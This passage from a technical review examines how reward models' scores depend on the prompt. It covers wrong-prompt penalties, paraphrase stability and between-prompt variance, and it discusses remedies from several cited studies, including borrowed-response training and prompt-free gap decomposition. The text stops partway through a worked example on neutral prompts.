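| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA | 3.37 | 3.35 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 |

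With random prompts, the penalty ranged from 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations. A response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of the four random ones in 88 percent of cases for Tulu 3 and in 94 to 99 percent for the other models. Penalties on the original HelpSteer data were similar, from 1.19 to 3.95 standard deviations.

Matching the prompts' length made almost no difference, so the penalty doesn't come from replacing short prompts with long ones. Choosing a prompt on a similar topic reduced the penalty only slightly, perhaps because few of the 519 prompts are really alike. The related tasks are a harder test, and on them the penalty fell clearly for every model except Tulu 3.

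In a smaller test on 170 to 199 single-question prompts, the replacement prompt was either a narrower question, covering only part of the original, or a broader one that included it. The penalties were 0.70 to 1.29 for the narrower question and 0.67 to 1.19 for the broader one. For five of the six models, the penalty shrinks as the new prompt gets closer to what the response answers. A good reward model should behave this way, so a large penalty for an unrelated prompt is a sign of desirable prompt sensitivity.

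Paraphrases moved scores far less than wrong prompts did, by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. The preprint also expresses this as a stability figure:

stability = 1 − (variance of a response's score across paraphrases / total variance of the scores)

It is between 0.95 and 0.99 for the six models. A value of 0.97 means that wording accounts for 3 percent of the total variance, or a standard deviation of about 0.17. That is small compared with the differences between good and bad responses across a whole dataset, but it may still push a response over a threshold or reverse the order of two closely scored responses to different prompts.

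A second language model checked the 1,407 paraphrases and classified 90 percent as keeping the original task. Leaving out the other paraphrases changed the average shift by at most 0.016 standard deviations.

The swapped prompts also give some evidence about offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a statistical model to all the scores, with separate terms for the prompt, the response, and whether the prompt was the response's own. The term for matching the original prompt was the largest, at 4 to 18 times the response term. Among mismatched pairs, changing the prompt moved the score about as much as changing the response. A response can therefore score much higher with one unrelated prompt than with another.

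### One stock reply under many prompts

The opposite test scores the same reply after every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." Since the reply never changes, any difference between its scores must come from the prompts.

A developer can't reliably remove the offsets by scoring the stock reply once for each prompt and subtracting the result from the real scores. For that to work, the stock reply's score would have to rise and fall with the average score of the real responses to each prompt. Across the six models, the highest rank correlation between the two was 0.40, for Tulu 3. It was about zero for ArmoRM and −0.30 for DPA. An empty reply gave correlations from −0.37 to 0.55.

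The match effect is a likely reason for these weak results. A stock reply, such as a polite promise to help, suits a vague request better than an arithmetic problem, so its score reflects both the prompt's offset and how poorly the reply fits the prompt. The average score of real responses also depends on how good those responses are, which a stock reply can't show. With a negative correlation such as DPA's, the proposed correction would be worse than no correction.

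The stock reply is more useful as a control for the related-task test. Qwen3-8B wrote the related tasks, so they might score lower than the original prompts whatever the response. The researchers therefore scored the stock reply under each original prompt and its three related tasks. By chance, the original prompt would score highest 25 percent of the time. It did so about that often for four of the six models, but 43 percent of the time for DPA and 47 percent for Skywork v0.2, so part of the related-task penalty in those two models comes from the prompts themselves. With the real responses, the original prompt scored highest in at least 94 percent of cases, so most of the effect comes from the match between prompt and response.

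### How much of the variation lies between prompts

A different measurement needs no new prompts, only several scored responses to each of many prompts. The between-prompt share is the fraction of score variance that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt:

share = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)

Here is an invented example with two responses to each of three prompts:

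| Prompt | Model scores | Mean score | Human ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 2 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| C | −1, −3 | −2 | 2, 0 | 1 |

The two scores for each prompt have a variance of 2, which is the within-prompt variance. The three mean scores (2, 0 and −2) have a variance of 4, but some of that is due to chance, because the mean of two scores would have a variance of 2/2 = 1 even if the prompts made no difference. Subtracting 1 from 4 leaves a between-prompt variance of 3, so the prompt's share of the total variance is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

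The human ratings have the same within-prompt variance, but their means (3, 2 and 1) have a variance of only 1, exactly what chance would produce. The estimated between-prompt variance and share are therefore both zero. When the means differ by less than chance predicts, the estimate is slightly negative. In practice, an estimate from three prompts would be nearly useless, and even with 519 prompts the uncertainty is about ±0.1.

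Model scores cluster by prompt more than human ratings do on both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, the six main models' shares range from 0.34 (URM) to 0.64 (Tulu 3). The share for human helpfulness ratings is −0.01 on the same responses and 0.02 in the much larger training set. On HelpSteer, the shares for all eighteen models tested, including three language-model judges, range from 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings.

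The mix of prompts affects these figures. On the single-question prompts in HelpSteer2, the six shares drop to between 0.28 and 0.45, so some of the clustering comes from combining short questions with long conversations. The scoring set-up can also affect them. URM's share rises from 0.34 to 0.57 without its end marker.

A high share doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong, because some prompts may really get better answers than others. Human ratings of some properties also have a high share. For complexity on HelpSteer2 it is 0.63, presumably because a question about physics gets complex answers from everyone.

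Noise in the ratings also makes the human share look too low, because an annotator's random errors affect each response separately and so add to the within-prompt variance. Dividing the share by the reliability of the ratings corrects for this, but HelpSteer has only one annotator per response, so its reliability is unknown. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took four plausible values from HelpSteer2, which gave corrected human shares of 0.32, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.55. At 0.55, people's ratings would cluster by prompt about as much as the models' scores do.

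Part of the clustering on HelpSteer also reflects real differences in quality. A model's average score for a prompt correlates with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Some of that correlation arises because both averages cover the same responses. When the researchers took the model's average from one half of the responses and the human average from the other half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. The human averages from the two halves correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.38.

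The HelpSteer2 gap is harder to attribute to noise, because correcting a share of zero for noise still gives zero. With the responses split in the same way, the models' averages have almost no correlation with the human ones. The annotators rated both responses to a prompt, so they may have graded them against each other and removed real differences between prompts. If they didn't, a third or more of the variance in the models' scores has little to do with helpfulness as people rated it.

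The share also depends on the scale. When Llama 3.1 70B judges responses in HelpSteer2, the share is 0.32 if computed from its grades, which bunch near 5, and 0.46 if computed from the ranks of those grades. Keeping the top 30 percent would select the same responses either way, apart from ties. In the invented example, adding 2 to both A scores and subtracting 2 from both C scores raises the share from 0.6 to 0.88 without changing any ranking within a prompt.

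For these reasons, neither the share nor the wrong-prompt penalty is a good basis for choosing a model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine models by the human ratings of the responses they selected from HelpSteer. The model with the lowest share and the one with the largest penalty each selected responses rated 0.04 to 0.09 points lower than those the best model selected, on a scale from 0 to 4.

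### Framing, typing errors and reworded instructions

Other researchers have also held responses fixed and changed the prompt. Their results at first seem less reassuring than a stability of 0.95 to 0.99.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and those based on Gemma have about 256,000. The researchers then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

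Scores for "best" and "greatest" agreed closely in all ten models. Changing the word to "worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but didn't simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens were poor answers to both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The framing also affected how steeply scores changed with sentiment. For "greatest", the slope was steeper among positive words than among negative words in eight of the ten models. For "worst", it was steeper among negative words, but only in five.

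The models also tended to give common words higher scores, and this tendency varied with the question too. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, more frequent words scored significantly higher in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing here, so the difference between two and five models suggests some sensitivity to wording.

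Single tokens are unusual responses, and many are only fragments of words or code. The agreement between "best" and "greatest" is a correlation over answers, so it can't show whether the two wordings have different offsets.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with five superficial changes to the prompt: quotation marks or similar formatting for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username at the end, a random web link at the end, and typos. They used the chat questions from the RM-Bench benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They measured each model's confidence in the preferred response, σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), before and after the change. An offset cancels in that difference, so the test detects only changes that affect the two responses differently.

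In their results table, 15 of the 26 models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence after at least one of the five changes. (According to the text, 21 failed on both prompt-side and response-side changes, which doesn't match the table.) The web link had a significant effect on 13 models, the username on 12 and the typing errors on 11, but the extra spaces affected only three and the emphasis two. Rewriting the responses instead, for example by translating them or using synonyms, lowered more models' confidence, and usually by more. Among the benchmark's other subjects, mathematics and code were much less affected than chat and safety.

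The largest instability is in robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read a written goal and a recording of a robot, then grade from 1 to 5 how far the robot got. The goal corresponds to the prompt and the recording to the response. The benchmark has 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrased goals, about nine for each recording. Three language models checked every paraphrase, and the researchers discarded it if any model found a difference in meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, this filter caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had rejected.

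The main measure, the score crossing rate, is the fraction of recordings that get a failing grade (1 or 2) with one paraphrase and a passing grade (4 or 5) with another. For fourteen general vision-language models, the rate ranged from 5 to 59 percent when the paraphrases only replaced words with synonyms, and from 16 to 61 percent when they described the desired end state instead of the action, or the reverse. Larger models did not reliably have lower rates. Two models trained specifically to grade robots had much lower rates, 3 percent for synonyms and 9 and 11 percent when the paraphrases switched between action and end state.

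Each recording has about nine paraphrases, and one odd grade among them counts as a crossing. Jeung and colleagues therefore also report how often a single paraphrase changes the verdict from the original wording. The worst model had a crossing rate of 61 percent, but only 26 percent of individual paraphrases changed its verdict. For the two specialised models, at most 4.5 percent of individual paraphrases did.

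### Why some results look stable and others fragile

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of model. The models with stability of 0.95 to 0.99 were trained to score responses, and the two specialised robot models were also fairly stable. The unstable robot graders were general models prompted to give a grade, much like a language-model judge. Training on scores may make a model less sensitive to wording. However, the robot comparison isn't a fair test of this, because the specialised models and the benchmark's recordings come from the same earlier project, which may have given those models an advantage.

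The changes to the prompt also differed. A language model's paraphrase is fluent text like the text reward models are trained on, whereas a random web link or a string of typing errors is less common in that training data. A link also adds content, so a reward model might reasonably favor responses that address it.

The effect sizes in *Reward Auditor* can also be large when the change in confidence is small, because Zang and colleagues divide the average loss of confidence by the standard deviation of the losses, not by the spread of the scores. If confidence falls by 0.01 on average and the falls have a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size is 0.5, even though a typical confidence has only gone from 0.80 to 0.79. The largest effect of a prompt change in their table is 0.53, which shows a consistent effect but not necessarily one that would change many decisions.

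The two text studies' results are fairly consistent for the four models they share, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. None of the five prompt changes significantly reduced the confidence of Skywork-V2, ArmoRM or URM. The username, the web link and the typing errors each significantly reduced the confidence of Skywork v0.2, which also has the largest paraphrase shift (0.23) and the lowest stability (0.95) of the six models in the preprint.

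Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran their paraphrase test only on reward models, so it provides no stability figure for language-model judges of text. They also left out 50 of the 519 prompts because Qwen3-8B produced no usable paraphrase. Those prompts had a median length of 113 words, against 40 for the rest, and half of them were multi-turn conversations. Anyone who scores long conversations would therefore do well to paraphrase a sample of their own prompts and measure the shift directly.

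## Checking whether preferences depend on the prompt

A large wrong-prompt penalty shows that a reward model's scores depend on the prompt, but not that the prompt affects which of two responses scores higher. The model may favour the longer, tidier or more fluent response whatever the user asked. Comparing two assistants on identical prompts cancels the offsets but doesn't correct this fault. If the model favours length, an assistant that writes long answers keeps its advantage on every prompt, including those that ask for one line.

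### How a model can fit its training data without the prompt

Preference datasets usually contain each pair of responses under only one prompt. If no response appears in more than one pair, a reward model that ignores the prompt, so that r(x, y) = q(y), could in principle score every chosen response above the rejected one and bring the Bradley–Terry loss close to zero.

A network doesn't have to memorise responses to do this, because simple features of the text often predict the annotators' choices. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset where the chosen response is the longer one in 80 percent of pairs, so a model that only counts tokens gets 80 percent of them right. They also show that if such a feature is perfectly correlated with how well a response serves the prompt, you can't tell from the preference data which of the two the annotators cared about.

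Better data can correct this fault, whereas no number of comparisons within prompts can correct an offset. Take a pair that appears twice in the data, with y₁ preferred under one prompt and y₂ under another. A model that ignores the prompt has the same gap d = q(y₁) − q(y₂) both times, so its total loss is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69 per comparison. A model that reads the prompt can get below 0.69 by having a positive gap under one prompt and a negative gap under the other.

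### The same pair under random prompts

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, for this fault. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and computed each pair's score gap under its own prompt, then under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. On both datasets, the new gaps stayed centred near the original values.

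This seems to conflict with the wrong-prompt penalties of one to nearly four standard deviations that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured in other models. Four invented scores show that both results are possible at once:

| | Own prompt | Random prompt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Response 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | |

Both responses lose 4 points because neither answers the random prompt, and the gap between them stays at 1. In general, if x′ replaces x for both responses,

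change in gap = penalty for y₁ − penalty for y₂

The wrong-prompt penalty mostly measures whether a response is on topic. Two responses to the same prompt are usually both on topic, so replacing the prompt can lower their scores by about the same amount. The gap between the scores changes only if the replacement affects one more than the other. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, but the studies tested different models, so we can't conclude that equal penalties explain the results. Scoring both responses in a pair with the same replacement prompts would measure the penalty and the change in the gap in a single run.

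The average gap can also stay the same when individual gaps change a lot. If a pair has a gap of 1 under its own prompt and gaps of −3, 1 and 5 under three others, the average over those three is still 1, but the preference reverses under the prompt with a gap of −3. Reporting how often the preference reverses, as well as the average gap, is therefore useful.

Random prompts are also a rather weak test of preference. If the prompt asks for a pancake recipe, neither of two essays on inflation is obviously the right choice, so a model that still scores the better essay higher may not be making an error.

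### Removing or swapping the question

Right answers are clearer in mathematics. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models trained on correctness labels, not preferences, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. It scored solutions with the question removed, with a question from another problem, and with random numbers in place of the original ones.

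Removing the question changed the scores least. Swapping questions changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

They then used the scores for best-of-n sampling. In one test, a small Llama 3.2 model wrote eight solutions to each problem and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose one. The figures are average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

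| Input to the reward model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% |
| Solutions with the right question | 35.2% |
| Solutions with no question | 32.2% |
| Solutions with another problem's question | 24.0% |

The reward model kept most of its usefulness when the question was removed, but with the wrong question it was no better than no selection. All the differences were small with a stronger solver, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Choosing among sixteen solutions raised accuracy from 64.4 to 66.5 percent when the reward model was given the question and to 66.1 percent when it was not.

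Xu and colleagues conclude that reward model scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it answers the question. But removing the question may have little effect because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and states what it is solving for, so the question can often be reconstructed from it. Supplying a wrong question has a large effect, which suggests that the scores do depend on whether the question and solution match when the model is given both.

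The last row of the table also limits the cancellation argument. If a wrong question lowered all eight scores equally, the reward model would still choose the same solution. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether all eight solutions to a problem got the same wrong question. If they did, the question clearly lowered some scores more than others. If each solution got a different question, differences between the questions' offsets could also have changed the ranking.

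### Prompts that should reverse the preference

A stronger test uses prompts that change which response is best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind with 1,097 instances. Each instance starts from one request, for which language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. In a separate call, a model read all four and wrote, for each, a prompt that only that response suits. For a request to define armed robbery, a terse, highly formal response got a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one got a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt has two paraphrases, so an instance has four responses and twelve prompts.

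This design gives an exact baseline for a model that ignores the prompt. Each pair of responses is compared twice, under two prompts that favour different responses. The model scores the same response higher both times, so its pairwise accuracy is 50 percent. It picks the best of the four responses 25 percent of the time, because the response it scores highest is the best one for only one of the four prompts.

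Zhou and Li tested 24 models. The figures below are for some of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ignored (calculated) | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3 DPO model, used as a scorer | 55.4% | 31.1% |

No model scored above 70.0 percent on pairs. The best score for choosing among four responses was 49.3 percent, from a much larger Qwen3 model that ranked all four at once. The DPO model scored only slightly above the baseline. The reward models use the prompt, but often not enough to change the ranking.

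The comparison between URM and Tulu 3 fits the cancellation argument. URM's wrong-prompt penalty is about three times as large as Tulu 3's, but its pairwise accuracy here is less than five points higher. One model can be much more sensitive than another to whether a response is on topic, but only slightly better at telling which on-topic response the user wants.

Zhou and Li also report how often a model ranks the four responses identically under a prompt and its two paraphrases. Skywork-V2 did so 58 percent of the time, and the large Qwen3 model only 16 percent. This consistency rate is hard to interpret alone, because a model whose rankings didn't depend on the prompt at all would score 100 percent. The two DPO models were consistent 56 and 59 percent of the time, but their pairwise accuracy was near 55 percent, so some of their consistency may come from rankings that depend too little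 on the prompt.

Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and the researchers inspected a random fifth of the data by hand. The benchmark covers only style, so a model could do badly on it and still detect when a response answers the wrong question or gets a fact wrong.

### Training with responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add pairs that a model can't rank correctly from the responses alone. For each prompt they borrow the chosen and rejected responses of two other randomly selected prompts, and label the new pairs by rule:

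| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| Both responses belong to the prompt | the annotators' choice |
| One belongs and one is borrowed | the one that belongs wins |
| Both are borrowed | tie |

Each prompt has two responses of its own and four borrowed from other prompts, which give up to fourteen new pairs, eight with a winner and six ties. The same response now wins under one prompt and loses under another, so its length or formatting no longer predicts the label.

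Pairs with one borrowed response train the model to prefer on-topic text, which could just raise the wrong-prompt penalty equally for all responses. The ties address the fault more directly because they train the model to shrink the score gap between two responses when neither fits the prompt.

Liu and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with and without the extra pairs. Adding the pairs raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. They also used each version to train a language model with DPO, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. Their reward model compares two responses and picks the better one, without scoring each separately. Anyone who needs scores has to adapt the method to a Bradley–Terry model, which has no built-in way to handle ties.

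The rules can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and both responses to that prompt comply. A refusal borrowed from another prompt would be better than either, but the rule marks it as the loser. The method relies on even the rejected response being acceptable for its own prompt.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes a related approach with synthetic data. It separates the attributes of an answer that should affect its reward from those that shouldn't, and uses this division to generate and label new answers.

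### Splitting the gap in two

Mao and colleagues object to training on mismatched pairs that nobody has judged. Their method uses other prompts only to analyse the model and trains only on the original pairs. They write the gap between two responses as a sum:

Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr_related(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr_free(y₁, y₂)

The prompt-free part is the same for every prompt. Mao and colleagues describe it as the preference the model would have if the prompt were unknown. The prompt-related part is what knowing the prompt adds.

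Many splits satisfy this equation, so they need a further condition. They require that preferences drawn from the prompt-related part contain no information about the model's average preference over prompts. This alone would allow a useless split in which one part is infinitely positive and the other infinitely negative, because a preference that never varies contains no information about anything. So they also require the prompt-related preferences to be as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset. They prove that a split meets both requirements if, for every pair,

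average over prompts of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr_free(y₁, y₂)) = 1/2

In other words, once the prompt-free part is removed, the model on average favours neither response.

The left side falls steadily as Δr_free rises, so a binary search can find the solution without a second reward model. The search starts with an interval wide enough to contain any possible gap and tries the midpoint. If the average is above 1/2, the midpoint is too low and becomes the new lower end. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end. Each step halves the interval, and the search stops when the interval is narrow enough.

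For example, suppose the gaps under three equally weighted prompts are 10, 0 and 0. The search gives a prompt-free gap of about 1.1, while the plain average is 3.3. Because σ flattens out for large gaps, a single extreme prompt has limited influence.

This is also part of their argument against averaging a response's scores over prompts. In their example, response 1 scores 1,000,000 on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while response 2 scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the rest. Response 1 has the higher average, 1,000 compared with 0.999, even though response 2 scores higher on 99.9 percent of prompts. The search would give a prompt-free gap of about −1, in favour of response 2.

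They add that scores under different prompts should not be combined because their levels can differ. This is too broad, since the offsets cancel if both responses are scored under the same prompts with the same weights. In their example, the prompts are the same for both responses, and the misleading result comes from one very large gap.

The average in the condition should give more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses. By Bayes' rule, the weight of prompt x is proportional to P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x). If the developer has the language model that wrote the responses, they can compute P(y₁, y₂ | x) from its token probabilities. When that model isn't available, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining 1 − p equally among the other sampled prompts.

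The choice of p can change the result a great deal. Suppose the gap is 4 under the pair's own prompt and 0 under every other prompt, as it would be for a model that depends heavily on the prompt. The prompt-free gap is about 0.5 if p is 0.2 and 2 if p is 0.5. If p is 1, the gap is 4, and the method attributes the whole preference to the responses. Because the estimate depends on the assumed p, comparisons between models should use the same p and the same prompts.

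### Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

A Bradley–Terry update increases the total score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but it doesn't control whether the prompt-free or the prompt-dependent part grows. If the model already scores the chosen response higher under almost any prompt, more training on that pair may strengthen the bias. If the prompt-free gap is negative, the model tends to score the rejected response higher regardless of the prompt, so increasing either part is an improvement.

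Mao and colleagues therefore train first on pairs whose prompt-free gap is below a threshold. They return the others to the dataset, where each can be drawn again a limited number of times. After each batch, a clustering algorithm divides the batch's prompt-free gaps into a low group and a high group, and the threshold moves partway toward the boundary between them.

The first test of the new rule used two altered versions of SHP, an open preference dataset, and a 1-billion-parameter model. In one version, the chosen response was longer in 80 percent of pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6 percent with ordinary training and 55.8 percent with the new rule.

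For the other version, they added reversed copies of half of the SHP pairs. Each copy flipped the label and added a length instruction to the prompt, asking for the shortest possible response if the originally chosen one was longer and the longest possible if it was shorter. Ordinary training on this data gave only 46.4 percent, compared with 52.0 percent on the original pairs alone, even though such data should teach a model to read the prompt. The new rule gave 51.6 percent. Mao and colleagues say this was because it prioritised the original pairs, so the recovery doesn't show that the model learned to follow the length instructions.

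They then compared three ways of training on ordinary preference data, including their own version of Liu and colleagues' method. Each figure is the mean of three runs:

| Test | Ordinary training | Borrowed responses | Small gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| RewardBench accuracy, Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
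| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 6.51 | 7.46 | 8.03 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates, and MT-Bench grades two-turn conversations. The RewardBench gains are large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03). The 1.1-point lead over borrowed responses after DPO is within the noise. RewardBench also tests for this fault only indirectly, because it doesn't check whether a preference reverses when the prompt changes.

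Mao and colleagues don't recommend using the prompt-related part as a score, because the estimate may be inaccurate if a real reward model isn't a sum of the two parts. In a simulation where the score was the product of the two parts, the method still gave smaller prompt-free gaps to most pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, which is enough for deciding the order of training. They also advise against splitting DPO scores, which can be very unstable when the prompt and response don't match.

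### Predicting the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how well a response fits its prompt by trying to recover the prompt from it. Using 20,000 prompts with four responses each, they trained a small linear decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from that of the response. The squared error of the prediction, s, is low if the response clearly reflects what the user asked. Padding and flattery differ among the four responses to a prompt, so they should help little with the prediction.

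In a test on 300 responses, the decoder gave the original a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 percent of cases. It gave the chosen response a lower error than the rejected one in 48.7 percent of cases, which is no better than chance. The error therefore partly reflects relevance but is almost no help in telling which on-topic response is better.

Lu and colleagues add the error to the Bradley–Terry loss:

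loss = −log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k · (s_chosen − s_rejected))

If the chosen response has the lower error, the added term is negative, which raises the loss. Training then widens the score gap more, whereas it widens the gap less if the chosen response has the higher error. The constant k sets the strength of this effect.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent, compared with 85.9 percent for borrowed responses. With the 2-billion-parameter version, borrowed responses did better (75.5 against 74.5 percent). Lu and colleagues also rewrote responses to helpfulness questions to be long and slightly off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model preferred an equally long on-topic version 50.0 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the new model preferred it 64.2 percent of the time. Slight drift is much harder to detect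 than a random prompt, and it is closer to the mistakes that assistants make.

### Preferences that should survive a change of prompt

Some prompt-free preferences are correct, although these remedies treat them as biases. A fluent paragraph is better than a garbled one for nearly every request. A response that invents a medical dose is worse than one that gives the right dose, even if the question was only loosely related. Training a model to rate every borrowed pair as a tie could weaken these correct preferences along with the preference for length.

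Safety is the hardest case for deciding how much a preference should depend on the prompt. People usually want a model to avoid giving instructions for serious harm however the request is worded, which is a reason for the preference not to depend much on the prompt. But a refusal is right only if the request is harmful, and a model that always prefers refusals would reject harmless questions too.

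The measured effects on safety are mixed. In Lu and colleagues' tests, borrowed responses lowered accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 89.7 to 81.0 percent for the larger model and from 83.2 to 68.9 percent for the smaller one. Their own method lowered it by 1.5 and 4.2 points, respectively. They explain that the decoder treats a refusal as off topic, while a dangerous answer closely matches the request. To limit the drop, they switch off the added term when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one, which affects about 7 percent of training pairs. In Mao and colleagues' tests, however, borrowed responses raised safety accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. The two teams used different base models, and Lu and colleagues had to add their own loss for ties, so the harm may depend on the implementation.

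Checking a model requires two kinds of response pairs. In the first kind, the preference should reverse with the prompt. For example, a one-line answer should score higher than a full explanation when the prompt asks for one line, and lower when it asks for an explanation. A model that ignores the prompt will get exactly one of the two prompts right for every such pair, so the useful measure is how often a model gets both right. In the second kind, such as a correct and an incorrect dose, the preference should stay the same under several reasonable prompts. A large score gap between the responses without a prompt is a good sign for this second kind of pair but a fault for the first.

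## Scoring every response under a neutral prompt

Developers often need to compare responses that an assistant wrote under different instructions. Suppose a parcel company tests two system prompts for its support assistant, one telling it to answer as a cheerful pirate and the other asking only for helpful answers. Both versions answer the same customers' questions, and the company wants to know which answers are better. If the reward model scores each answer under the system prompt that produced it, the prompts' offsets don't cancel. An obvious remedy is to score every answer under one fixed prompt, called a neutral prompt.

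Scoring every response under the same neutral prompt removes the offset. But the score still depends on how well each response fits that prompt, and even a bland prompt can fit one version's responses better than the other's. In the one set of tests that measured this on released models, rescoring under a generic instruction also removed most of the scores' agreement with human ratings.

### Five choices of prompt

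| Prompt that the reward model reads | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|
| Each response's own prompt | How well did each response follow its own instructions? |
| The customer's request without the system prompt | Which response is better for someone who sent only this request? |
| One generic instruction, or an empty prompt | Which text scores higher when the model knows almost nothing about the task? |
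| Every prompt in turn | Which response wins under which instructions? |
| Several prompts, with the scores averaged | Which response does better over this mix of instructions? |

Reward models usually score each response with its own prompt. In Lambert's worked example of rejection sampling, which keeps high-scoring responses for further training, a language model writes four responses to each of five prompts, and a reward model scores all twenty this way. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall selects two responses to prompt 3, at 0.9 and 0.7, and none to prompt 5, whose best response scores 0.6. If prompt 5's offset were 0.2 lower than prompt 3's, that alone could explain why prompt 5's best response was not selected.

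Removing only the system prompt leaves the customer's request, so the score can still reflect whether the pirate answered it. This option only works for comparing responses to the same request. It also favours any version that had no system prompt, or a bland one, because the shortened prompt is the same as that version's original prompt or close to it.

Researchers already use this option to make training data. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) describes contrastive prompting, in which a language model answers a request twice, once with an added prompt that encourages good output and once with one that encourages bad output. The two answers then become a preference pair for the request alone. The method assumes that the answer written under the encouraging prompt is still better when the added prompts are removed. That is plausible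 if the prompts asked for careful and careless work, but prompts that assign two personas don't imply which answer is better.

A generic instruction such as "Please respond." works for any collection of responses, including answers to unrelated questions, but it gives the reward model the least information about what each response was for. Scoring every response under every prompt gives the most information but requires the most scores. With four personas, each request needs sixteen instead of four. The benchmark by Zhou and Li uses this crossed design, with four responses and prompts written to favour each one.

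### What a common prompt cancels

Suppose a reward model scores every response under every prompt. Taking out μ, the mean of all the scores, turns the earlier three-part sum into one with four parts:

r(x, y) = μ + c(x) + q(y) + m(x, y)

The prompt effect c(x) is now the prompt offset measured from μ, or the average score under prompt x minus μ. The response effect q(y) is the average score of response y minus μ. The match effect m(x, y) is what remains of the score after subtracting μ, c(x) and q(y).

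If each response keeps its own prompt, the difference between two scores is

r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) = [c(x₁) − c(x₂)] + [q(y₁) − q(y₂)] + [m(x₁, y₁) − m(x₂, y₂)]

Under a common prompt z, it is

r(z, y₁) − r(z, y₂) = [q(y₁) − q(y₂)] + [m(z, y₁) − m(z, y₂)]

The prompt effect cancels for any z, even an odd prompt that lowers every score by 10 points. The match effect stays, but it now measures how well each response fits z, a prompt neither response was written for. The prompt z is neutral between the two responses only if m(z, y₁) equals m(z, y₂), and a short or vague prompt doesn't guarantee that.

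### The pirate and the plain answer

Let P be the persona prompt and N the plain one, with y_P and y_N the answers written under them. The scores are invented:

| | Pirate answer y_P | Plain answer y_N |
|---|---|---|
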